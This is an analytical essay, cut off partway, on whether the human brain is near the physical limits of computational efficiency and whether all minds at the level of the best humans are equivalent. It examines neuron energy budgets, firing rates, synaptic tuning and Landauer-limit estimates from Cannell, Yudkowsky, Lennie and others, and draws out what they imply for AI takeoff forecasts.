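# Is human cognition near the limit of efficiency, and is all cognition at the level of the best humans equivalent?

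## The two claims and what each would have to show

How far artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass people depends in part on how much room there is to improve on human cognition. Two claims would make that room small. The efficiency claim is that the human brain is already close to the greatest efficiency that physics or engineering allows. Efficiency means useful output per unit of a stated resource, such as operations per joule or skill gained per example seen. The equivalence claim is that minds at or above the level of the best humans can all do the same things. A stronger mind might then be faster than a great mathematician, remember more, or make fewer mistakes, but it could do nothing that was impossible for the mathematician.

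Neither claim implies the other. A brain could waste nearly all its energy and still be able to learn anything that any mind can learn, or it could use energy very efficiently and be unable to grasp things that some larger mind finds easy. But the claims do support each other. If all cognition at the level of the best humans is equivalent, the remaining ways for a machine to outperform people are speed and memory, and limits on efficiency apply to both because they require energy and space.

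### Why forecasters care

The efficiency claim matters to forecasters because it affects takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it. Jacob Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than the practical physical limits allow, hardware could keep improving about a millionfold after AI had matched the brain. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, but an AI that helped improve its own hardware might do it much faster, which would be a hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the available improvement by the time they match it, and takeoff will be slower.

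The figure of six orders of magnitude goes back to 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) to attack it. His figure of two decades assumes one doubling a year, since a million is about twenty doublings. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, usually means a doubling about every two years, and at that pace the same improvement would take forty years.

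Both branches of the conditional concern how quickly AI moves past human level. Neither has AI stopping there.

If the equivalence claim is true, people could in principle follow anything that an AI worked out, given enough time and patience. Otherwise, some of what an advanced AI knows may be permanently out of human reach.

### The brain in figures

The brain computes with nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches at its end, and the branch tips form synapses, contact points where an arriving spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

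Neuroscientists usually put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion. Cannell uses about 80 billion, and Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives a round 100 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10^14 to 10^15, or about one thousand to twelve thousand per neuron. Cannell uses 2 × 10^14.

The brain makes up 2 percent of body weight and uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20. Cannell's figure is 10 watts, but a twofold difference matters little in a dispute about factors of ten and of a million. If 20 watts were divided evenly among the synapses, each would get at most a fifth of a trillionth of a watt, and much of the argument over energy is about how much computing the brain does with that power.

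### Three meanings of "limit"

People who call the brain "near the limit" may mean the limits set by physical law, which no design can beat. These include the speed of light and the Landauer limit, the least heat that a device must release when it erases one bit of information. Others may mean the limit of known engineering, which is below what physics permits and shifts as techniques change, or the best that evolution could do with living cells.

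Work on the thinnest axons shows how easy it is to slide from one meaning to another. Axons carry spikes using ion channels, proteins that act as tiny valves in the cell's membrane. Random thermal motion can open a channel at the wrong moment. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference, but a thin axon has few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false spike. The smallest real axons probably misfire this way about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Laughlin told Scientific American that neurons in the cortex are working "pretty close to the physical limit".

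The noise is physical, but the bound applies only to wires that signal with ion channels, which metal wires don't have. So this is a limit of the third kind, on what evolution can do with cells. In the same article, the biologist Heinrich Reichert says that engineers can start a design from scratch, whereas evolution is limited to parts that have existed for half a billion years.

A second piece of evidence in the article is limited in the same way. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look very different, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory for events share one basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same design, there may well be little left to improve in it. But these circuits are all made of neurons, so the similarity is evidence about the best way to arrange neurons and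 doesn't show what could be built from other parts.

Cannell means the engineering limit. He restricts his claim to conventional irreversible computers, which erase information and give off their signal energy as heat. Ordinary chips and brains both do this. His claim doesn't cover reversible computers, which would avoid erasing information and recover the signal energy, or quantum computers. He regards neither as practical in the near future.

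In *Brain Efficiency* he concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be under three further constraints: a power budget of 10 watts, a limit on how much heat its surface can shed (which he takes to imply a radius of about 10 centimetres), and a lifetime's training of about ten billion "percepts", each roughly one glance or one word. The claim does not cover a machine that fills a warehouse and draws megawatts.

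### From an efficient brain to a ceiling on AI

Efficiency is different from capability, which is what a system can do regardless of the resources it uses. A moped goes several times further on a litre of petrol than a removal van, but only the van can move a piano.

An argument from the brain's efficiency to a ceiling on AI has to get across that gap. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The human brain is near the limit on some measure of efficiency.
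2. Machines face the same limit.
3. That measure caps capability.
4. Therefore AI cannot far exceed humans.

The first premise is incomplete without a measure of efficiency. Cannell distinguishes several: operations per joule, operations per unit of area or volume, time taken on learned tasks, the size and depth of the circuits for basic operations, and the amount of data a learner needs. A brain could do well on one of these and badly on another. Cannell says the brain is about a million times slower than a digital computer, but he defends the slowness as a good use of a small energy budget. He also concedes a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient at tasks that became economically important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. He sets aside the mind's software, meaning the learned methods people use to find new theories of physics or to reason about investments.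 This is a large exclusion for any argument that intelligence has a ceiling, because finding new theories is much of what people hope or fear AI will do better.

The word "limit" must also mean the same thing in the first two premises. If it means the best that evolution could do with cells, the first premise is fairly plausible, since natural selection has had a very long time to work on neurons. But the second premise then fails, because chips contain no neurons. If "limit" means the best that physical law allows, machines face it by definition, but the first premise then requires measurements showing that the brain is close to that limit. In Cannell's engineering sense, both premises depend on a forecast of which future technologies will count as practical, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

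The third premise extends the argument from the brain to AI, and it is the hardest to defend. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, readers asked Cannell why the builders of an AI could not simply use more material and more power. He replied that they could, up to a point. In his view, brute force overcomes efficiency constraints "somewhat", so energy is not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he thinks it is for superintelligence.

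Cannell also does not accept the conclusion that humans are near the top. He told the same readers that he thinks it obvious that we will end up with AIs much smarter than humans, mainly because they will run faster on much more power. By his figure of 10 watts for the brain, a one-gigawatt power station could run 100 million artificial minds if engineers eventually match the brain's efficiency. He argues against one particular story, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, designs far better hardware, and improves by many orders of magnitude in a very short time. One can reject that story and still expect machines to become much smarter than people.

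The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes closer to the conclusion when he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Kelly (2017) observes that every physical quantity known to science is finite and infers that intelligence must be finite too. Even if it is, that does not tell us where the maximum lies, and a lack of evidence that it is far above us is not evidence that it is close. Kelly also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions and expects machines to beat people on a good number of them, so he does not hold the simple version of the conclusion either. He doubts only that any one machine will do everything better. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to his essay from Princeton CITP, finds such arguments unconvincing and considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

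### Two forms of the equivalence claim

The weak form of the equivalence claim is that any mind past some threshold of generality could in principle understand anything another mind can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch holds a view of this kind about what he calls universal explainers.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, reaches a related position from the theory of computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, set out in *A New Kind of Science*, is that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost all processes that are not obviously simple reach it. He applies this to minds in *Philosophical implications*, a note to the book, writing that "above a certain threshold there is an ultimate equivalence between possible intelligences."

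Wolfram's threshold is very low. He expects all sorts of systems in nature to show features that people used to think unique to intelligence. An equivalence that broad cannot single out the best humans, because it also holds between them and ordinary humans, and no one treats those two groups as interchangeable at proving theorems. Anyone who sets the threshold at the level of the best humans needs a separate reason for doing so.

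Time is the other difficulty. Kelly, who is not defending superintelligence, grants that all thinking is equivalent if one ignores time and memory, but notes that no real computer has unlimited amounts of either. Wolfram's own work strengthens this point. He argues that even someone with a correct model of a system may have to work out its consequences step by step. Two minds with the same model would then be equal in principle, but one that could take a billion steps a second would reach the answer long before a much slower one. The weak form could therefore be entirely true and still allow an enormous practical gap between minds.

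The strong form is that the way experts actually think is isomorphic across fields, meaning that it has the same structure in each, so every part and step in one field maps onto a part and step in another. On this view, a chess master choosing a move, a surgeon planning an operation and a physicist setting up a calculation are doing the same thing with different contents, and anyone who has mastered one field already has everything that expertise consists of. The strong form seems to have no standard author, so this statement of it is a reconstruction, and someone may well hold a better version.

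The equivalence claim has a formal relative in computer science, although that is a thesis about problems, not about thinking. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy imagines a function that can compute anything that at least one human mind can compute. A problem is AI-complete if this function can solve it and every other problem the function can solve can be converted into it reasonably quickly. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to give answers like a person's. Any problem that some human can solve can be converted into this test by putting it to the machine as a question, with the human's solution as the expected answer. Chess does not qualify, because a starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information.

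This falls well short of the strong form. A physics problem rewritten as a Turing test question still requires all the same physics, and the rewriting doesn't show whether the solver thinks like a chess master. Yampolskiy also defines a class of AI-hard problems, which are at least as hard as AI-complete ones and may not be solvable by any person. He includes programming in this class, reasoning that people cannot complete every possible programming assignment.

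A defender of the strong form would therefore need evidence from experts themselves that skill in different fields relies on the same mental processes. Even if all human experts think in the same way, the reason might be that they have similar brains, and a mind with a different structure could still do better. A shared method also does not guarantee equal results. If two chess programs use the same search procedure, the one that looks ten moves further ahead will usually win.

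## What the brain spends energy on and how often neurons fire

The argument that the brain is near a limit rests largely on its energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, and much of that power goes to pumping ions back across the membranes of nerve cells after each signal. Physiologists have calculated in some detail how much energy this pumping takes, which also lets them work out how often a neuron can fire with the energy available.

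### Why a spike costs energy

A resting neuron stores energy, much like a charged battery. It keeps sodium ions outside its membrane and potassium ions inside, and its interior sits about 70 millivolts below the surrounding fluid. When the neuron fires, channels open and sodium rushes in, changing the voltage by about 100 millivolts. Potassium channels then open, potassium flows out, and the voltage returns to rest. The ions flow down their electrochemical gradients, so these steps use no fuel. The neuron uses energy afterwards, when a protein pump pushes the sodium back out, consuming one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions.

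Sengupta and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, give three reasons why action potentials use so much energy. A robust signal needs a voltage swing of more than 50 millivolts. The spike also has to charge the membrane of a long, branching axon. The sodium and potassium currents overlap in time, so some of the incoming sodium merely cancels out potassium that is already leaving.

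In rodent cortex, a spike travels through about 4 centimetres of axon that is 0.3 micrometres thick. Charging the membrane of the axon, the cell body and the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) takes at least 290 million sodium ions. Pumping them out uses about 96 million ATP molecules, and more if the sodium and potassium currents overlap.

Synapses also use energy. An arriving spike may cause a synapse to release a vesicle, a small packet of a transmitter chemical, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving cell, and roughly 100 ions flow in for each glutamate molecule released. Releasing one vesicle and responding to it uses about 164,000 ATP molecules. The receiving cell uses 84 percent of these, mostly to pump ions back out. Even a silent neuron uses energy, because ions leak through its membrane and it has to pump them back.

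### The rodent budget and its revisions

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up energy uses like these for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They assumed that neurons fire four times a second on average. They multiplied the minimum sodium entry by four, a figure from the squid giant axon, to allow for overlapping currents. They estimated that a spike uses about 380 million ATP molecules and that the roughly 2,000 vesicles it releases account for another 330 million. Signalling used a total of 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Measured consumption in rat grey matter is 33 to 50 micromoles, and the difference could cover the ordinary upkeep of cells.

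The factor of four is wrong for mammals. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, recorded from thin axons in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The sodium current dies away quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two hardly overlap, and sodium entry was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. The ratio varies between cells. Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, found a ratio of 1.6 in the axons of a fast-firing inhibitory neuron. It is around 2 in the axons of some large cortical neurons.

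Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the 2001 calculation with a ratio of 1.24, which comes from cortical neurons. This lowered the estimated energy used by spikes by 69 percent and total signalling energy by about a third, to 20.4 micromoles.

| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
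|---|---|---|
| Synaptic currents in the receiving cell | 34% | 50% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Holding cells at rest | 13% | 20% |
| Calcium entry and vesicle release | 3% | 5% |
| Recycling the transmitter | 3% | 4% |

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the 2001 budget also underestimated the energy synapses use, because it assumed too low a rate of vesicle release. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of brain imaging, adds that recycling vesicles may take more energy than the budgets assume. Synapses now seem to use the larger share, though the exact shares depend on firing rates and release probabilities that nobody knows very well.

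### What the human cortex can afford

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked in the other direction. He started from the energy supply of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, subtracted the energy used for everything except spikes, and estimated how many spikes the rest could power.

1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and burns 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. This yields 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute.
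2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10^21, runs the sodium pumps.
3. Holding neurons and their supporting cells at rest takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for the pumping that spikes require.
4. Human neurons are larger than those of rats and have more synapses, so a spike costs 3.3 times as much. Lennie puts it at 2.4 × 10^9 ATP, of which 2.2 × 10^9 goes on pumping.
5. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, the remainder pays for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one spike every six seconds.

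Neurons active in a task can fire much faster than this. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy budget is enough for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, assuming the others don't fire at all. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes per second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

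The brain's energy budget also seems nearly fixed. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often adds less than 5 percent to baseline energy use. If one part of the cortex becomes much more active, the rest can't do so at the same time.

### Why estimates of the firing rate differ

Lennie calculated a rate of 0.16 spikes per second for human cortex, far below the 4 in the rodent budget. The two numbers are not competing estimates of the same thing, because 4 was an input to Attwell and Laughlin's calculation. They took it from the top of the range of averages (1.5 to 4) that other researchers had recorded from freely moving rats. The species also differ, with human cortex using about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex and more energy per spike.

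Lennie's result is also the difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to both. If the pumps take 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the firing rate the cortex can sustain drops to 0.02 spikes per second, while at 60 percent it rises to 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose use gives 0.51. When Lennie set several parameters at once to values that favoured more firing, he got 0.94.

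Lennie's energy budget includes the old factor of four. Replacing it with 1.24, to reflect the discovery that mammalian spikes use little energy, raises his estimated firing rate only to about 0.22 spikes per second, because most of the energy for a human spike is used at synapses.

Individual regions can be more active than the average. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that this increase would support 0.8 spikes per second if the neurons had been silent beforehand. It would support 5 per second if they had already been firing at 3 per second, the average he and his colleagues found in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised monkeys.

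Electrode recordings from human patients show much higher firing rates. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*, the cells that researchers typically record fire tens to hundreds of times a second. But researchers detect neurons by their spikes, so they can easily miss quiet cells. Lennie makes the same point about recordings from monkeys. The recordings and the energy budget are compatible if a small minority of neurons does most of the firing.

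Forecasters have mostly used the low figures. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) follows Lennie and describes an average much above one spike per second as unlikely. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumes that each synapse handles about one spike every two seconds. For the human cortex as a whole, an average below one spike per second seems more likely than an average of several. The energy figures can't narrow the range much further, so any count of the brain's operations is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

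### Sparse firing and unreliable synapses

When spikes use a lot of energy, the brain can save energy by representing things with few of them, though not with as few as possible. Attwell and Laughlin give the example of a brain that has to represent 100 different conditions, one at a time. It could use 100 neurons, one for each condition, with only one firing. Or it could represent each condition with a pair of firing neurons, which would take only 15 neurons because they form 105 different pairs.

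Suppose a neuron uses energy R at rest and an extra A when it fires. The first scheme uses 100R + A, and the second, which uses pairs, takes 15R + 2A. At a low firing rate, where A and R are about equal, pairs need about a sixth of the energy. At 4 spikes per second, A is about 6.4R, and pairs (27.8R) also use slightly less energy than trios drawn from 10 neurons (29.2R). The more energy each spike takes, the smaller the most efficient active group. Using the higher energy of human spikes, Lennie estimates that it is most efficient to have between 1 and 4 percent of neurons active. The cortex doesn't have enough energy to keep even that fraction active everywhere at once.

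Synapses also seem to save energy, because many of the spikes that reach them trigger no release of neurotransmitter. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that release fails three times out of four, and Lennie assumed half the time. Each failure saves the energy a vesicle would have used, but it also makes the synapse noisier.

Information theory helps to explain why the noise may be worth accepting. In the simplest case, a channel carries ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal to noise, so one bit requires S = 3 and two bits require S = 15. If S grows in proportion to the energy used, sending two bits through one channel takes 15 units of energy, while sending one bit through each of two noisier channels takes 6 in total. Measurements in the blowfly retina are consistent with this. A single chemical synapse uses about 10^4 ATP molecules per bit, while a whole photoreceptor or a spiking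 neuron, where the signal is stronger, uses 10^6 to 10^7.

However, saving energy may not be the main reason synapses are unreliable. *High probability neurotransmitter release sites represent an energy efficient design* (2016) reports that the release sites most likely to respond to a spike are closest to the energy optimum, but that the busiest terminals have less reliable sites. The paper attributes this to natural selection favouring endurance over energy efficiency at these terminals, because a reliable site can't sustain a high rate of release.

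### Do synapses get the most from their energy?

The most direct test comes from the synapse between the optic nerve and the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the visual cortex. In *Energy-efficient information transfer by visual pathway synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) studied living brain slices with a dynamic clamp, a device that injects current into a cell to mimic stronger or weaker synapses. Making the synaptic current larger than normal increased the flow of information, but the information transmitted per unit of energy was highest at the current's natural size. A later paper from the same group, *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (Harris, Engl and colleagues, 2019), describes this synapse as maximising energy efficiency rather than information transfer.

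Other synapses are similarly tuned for different resources. In *Central synapses release a resource-efficient amount of glutamate*, Savtchenko, Sylantyev and Rusakov combined recordings with simulations and found that two kinds of rat synapse produce the greatest possible current per molecule of glutamate released.

Two 2026 preprints try to explain this kind of result. In *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton describe a synapse by the number of its release sites, the chance that each releases a vesicle, and the size of the response to one vesicle. Many combinations of the three give the same synaptic strength, but some are noisier than others. Defining precision as the inverse of the noise variance, they derived the greatest precision a synapse can achieve for each energy budget and found that it rises as the fifth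 power of the energy. Data from five published studies lay close to this limit.

Stone (2026), in *Efficient Coding Predicts Synaptic Conductance*, combined the boundary with Shannon's formula for information. The resulting prediction is that a synapse's efficiency is proportional to log(1 + cG^2.5)/G, where G is its conductance (how readily it passes current) relative to its natural value and c is a constant. This curve accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in the 2015 data. When Stone let the exponent vary, the best fit was 2.45, close to the predicted 2.5.

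Stone chooses the model's constant c, about 8.3, so that efficiency peaks at the natural conductance, where the experiment had already found the peak. His claim that the model has no free parameters is therefore too strong. The measured 4.7 bits per spike would imply a c of about 26, which would put the peak at roughly two thirds of the natural conductance. So the model helps to explain how efficiency falls away from its peak, but not why the peak is at the natural conductance.

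The peak is also fairly flat. By Stone's formula, doubling a synapse's natural conductance would reduce its efficiency by only about 13 percent, and halving it would reduce efficiency by about 19 percent. A synapse could be well off its optimum without wasting much energy, so finding one near its optimum is weaker evidence of fine tuning than it sounds.

### Tuning and physical limits

All these results compare real neurons with an ideal neuron. Alle, Roth and Geiger report that a spike uses 1.3 times the minimum sodium needed to charge that particular membrane through that particular voltage. A shorter axon or a smaller voltage swing would lower that minimum. Harris and colleagues varied only the strength of a synapse. Like the noise limit on thin axons, these optima apply only to devices built from cells.

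Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, write that nature has optimised brains to operate efficiently within geometric, biophysical and energy constraints. The claim that brains are near the limit of efficiency should include those constraints, because brains use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum without them. An ATP molecule supplies about 27 times the energy of the Landauer limit, so even the 10^4 ATP per bit used at the blowfly's synapse is some 270,000 times that limit. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put the gap at a factor of 10^8 for computation in human neurons.

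There is still a good argument that this tuning leaves little waste. A child's brain uses nearly half of the body's energy, so animals with more efficient brains had an advantage. Researchers have found tuning in the timing of ion channels, the strength of synapses and the release of glutamate. The most obvious waste in the 2001 budget, that spikes used four times the minimum energy, was a mistake carried over from squid. Better measurements might show that other apparent waste isn't real either. Some of the constraints also apply outside biology, since any machine built from noisy parts has to spend energy to make its signals stand out, and any ordinary machine with many parts has to charge the wires between them. If those constraints matter most, engineers starting from scratch would face them too. This is roughly Cannell's view.

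I find the argument convincing for neurons and much less so for computers.

Selection works on whole animals, and energy per bit is only one of the things that affect survival, as the busy terminals with unreliable release sites suggest. Cells also use energy for upkeep that a chip does not need. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, note that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to processing information. They blocked different kinds of upkeep in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 percent of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18 percent.

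In Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex, maintaining cells at rest takes 38 percent of the energy, while pumping ions back across the membrane after spikes takes only 13 percent. Chips also leak power when idle, but the biology doesn't show that they must leak as much. The tuning of neurons gives good reason to think that small changes to them would save little energy, but recordings from neurons can't show how much a machine could save with different materials, voltages and wires.

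## The least energy a computation needs

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which is one kind of step in a computation. This minimum is the same for neurons, transistors and any other device at the same temperature, so it allows comparisons between the brain and machines that nobody has built yet. Published estimates of how far the brain is from this minimum range from a factor of 1.26 to a factor of about 100 million. The estimates differ only slightly in how much power they assume the brain uses, but they differ in what they count as one step of the brain's computing and which machines they treat as a fair comparison.

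### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy in 1961. A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, and erasing it means putting it into state 0 whatever state it was in. Erasure reduces the possible states from two to one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

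Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the device loses. When an amount of heat Q flows into surroundings at absolute temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. The least heat that an erasure can release is therefore the Q for which Q/T equals k ln 2:

Q = kT ln 2

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, says that Landauer's formula is little more than a restatement of the definition of temperature. Temperature is the energy needed to move a unit of entropy into the surroundings, and the formula gives the energy needed for one bit.

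A box containing a single gas molecule gives the same answer. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half of the box and 1 when it is in the right half. Pushing a piston in from the right to the middle erases the bit, because the molecule must then be on the left. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, and the work needed to halve the volume against that pressure is kT ln 2. The molecule passes this energy to the walls as heat.

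Riedel says the temperature that matters for the brain is that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them. At 37°C, or 310 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists often use the electronvolt (eV), which is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. In this unit the limit is 0.0185 eV, which most people in the dispute round to 0.02.

The formula applies only when the two states are equally likely and all the heat goes into surroundings at one temperature, as the physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). More generally, the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy (measured in units of k). If a bit is already 0 nine times out of ten, erasing it removes less uncertainty and needs only 47 percent as much energy.

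Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 erases no information, because flipping it again restores the original. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three different pairs of inputs.

### What 20 watts could pay for

At 3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses and each receives one spike a second, that is more than 30 million erasures for every synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse). A brain using 20 watts at the Landauer limit would therefore have to erase about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo, every time a spike reached a synapse.

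Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used this kind of calculation as an upper limit when it investigated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Its interviewers asked several physicists about a rounded figure of 10^22 erasures a second. Riedel was very convinced that the brain can't exceed it. Wolpert accepted it as a first rough bound but thought a rigorous version would need a large research project.

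Neither of them thought the brain was anywhere near the limit of efficiency. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the vast majority of the brain's processes, such as cell maintenance, generate entropy but have nothing to do with computing. The nerves that carry a signal to kick your leg use far more energy than the minimum needed to send the few bits that specify how hard to kick. He suspected this is partly due to redundancy, because a nerve has so many moving parts. He also mentioned biological systems that use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

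Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. He helped calculate that ribosomes use only about a hundred times the Landauer minimum for their computation, so biology can come fairly close to the limit in at least one place. But a ribosome works on single molecules, whereas a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He also told Open Philanthropy that the brain's huge energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has heavily optimised it, but that "we are basically clueless about how the brain's computation works".

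### Yudkowsky's factor of half a million

In 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, based on the work its ion pumps do. In the passage that Cannell criticizes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky writes that every piece of a neuron's wiring must pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can carry another spike. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100 percent efficient. He writes that evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to work on the enzyme and much less time to work on neurons.

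The passage contains no derivation, but we can work backwards. If the brain used only one part in 500,000 of its 20 watts to erase bits, that would be 40 microwatts, enough for about 1.3 × 10^16 erasures a second. With 2 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, each event would account for about 67 bits. That is a plausible amount of information for a synapse to process, if anything a generous one.

The ion pumps could easily account for waste on this scale. One ATP molecule supplies about 27 times the Landauer limit and pumps out three sodium ions, so each ion takes about nine times the limit. Using half a million times the limit per bit therefore corresponds to pumping about 55,000 sodium ions for every bit.

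*Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* gives a reason to treat the pumping as the brain's version of erasure. If a neuron is a kind of memory, restoring its resting voltage after a spike resets the memory for the next use. The size of the gap between the brain's energy use and the limit depends on how much information each reset is assumed to erase. Lennie estimates that a spike in human cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects at synapses. If the spike conveyed only one bit in total, the brain would be 65 billion times above the limit, and Yudkowsky's figure would greatly understate the gap.

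### Cannell's minimum for a synapse

Cannell thinks that half a million is wrong because a synapse does much more than erase a few bits, and because a usable bit takes much more energy than the Landauer limit. His argument in *Brain Efficiency* has four steps:

1. A reliable bit needs up to about 1 eV, some 50 times the Landauer limit.
2. Each time a spike arrives, the synapse does roughly one analog multiplication. It multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, using a physical quantity such as the size of a current to represent the result.
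3. An analog multiplication with 8-bit precision, meaning that it can distinguish 256 levels, needs about 100,000 charge carriers, such as ions or electrons.
4. At about 0.1 eV per carrier, the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

Thermal noise determines how much energy a reliable bit needs. If an energy barrier of height E separates a device's two states, random thermal motion carries the device over it with a probability of about e^(-E/kT). When E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the device holds no information. At body temperature, a barrier of 0.1 eV reduces the error rate to about 2 percent, and one of 1 eV reduces it to less than one in 10^16. Computer chips need error rates near the lower figure. Synapses can work with noisier carriers, so Cannell assumes 0.1 eV per carrier and uses many carriers to compensate for the noise.

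The number of carriers follows from a formula for how much information a noisy count can hold. If N carriers each go astray with probability α, the count carries about

log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe · N · α(1 − α)) bits.

Cannell uses an error rate of 0.06, which fits a voltage of about 70 millivolts. This makes 2πe · α(1 − α) close to 1, so the formula simplifies to ½ log₂ N. Eight bits therefore need 2^16 carriers, or 65,536, which he rounds to 100,000.

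At 0.1 eV each, the 65,536 carriers in one multiplication use about 6,600 eV, or 10^-15 joules. If 2 × 10^14 synapses each handle a spike every two seconds, they do 10^14 multiplications a second and need about 0.1 watts. Cannell allows that one synaptic event may be worth up to about ten operations, and at ten the total would be 1 watt, so his arithmetic is right. He also estimates a similar minimum for the brain's wiring, and concludes that a brain of this size is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

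The minimum depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each extra bit requires four times as many carriers. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits for the average synapse, and research suggesting that artificial neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. A 5-bit multiplication needs only 1,024 carriers. If every synapse worked at that precision, the minimum would be 1.6 milliwatts, 1/64 of the 8-bit figure. Cannell answers that synapses vary and that the most precise ones dominate the total. This is true, but it makes up only part of the difference. If a tenth of synapses had 8-bit precision and the rest had 5-bit precision, the minimum would be about 12 milliwatts.

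Cannell's calculation predicts that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical synaptic event, and he is encouraged that about that many do. The match is good evidence that synapses don't use many times more ions than an 8-bit analog multiplier would, but it doesn't show that thinking requires 8-bit analog multiplications. Simulating every droplet in a waterfall would take an enormous number of multiplications, but the waterfall doesn't need to do them to fall. Similarly, imitating a synapse may take far more multiplications than doing the synapse's job. Cannell treats what thinking requires as a question about the brain's software, which he mostly sets aside.

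### Getting the signal energy back

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes the claims about the 1 eV bit and analog multiplication. A high energy barrier keeps a bit stable, but thermodynamics doesn't require the device to lose the barrier's energy as heat.

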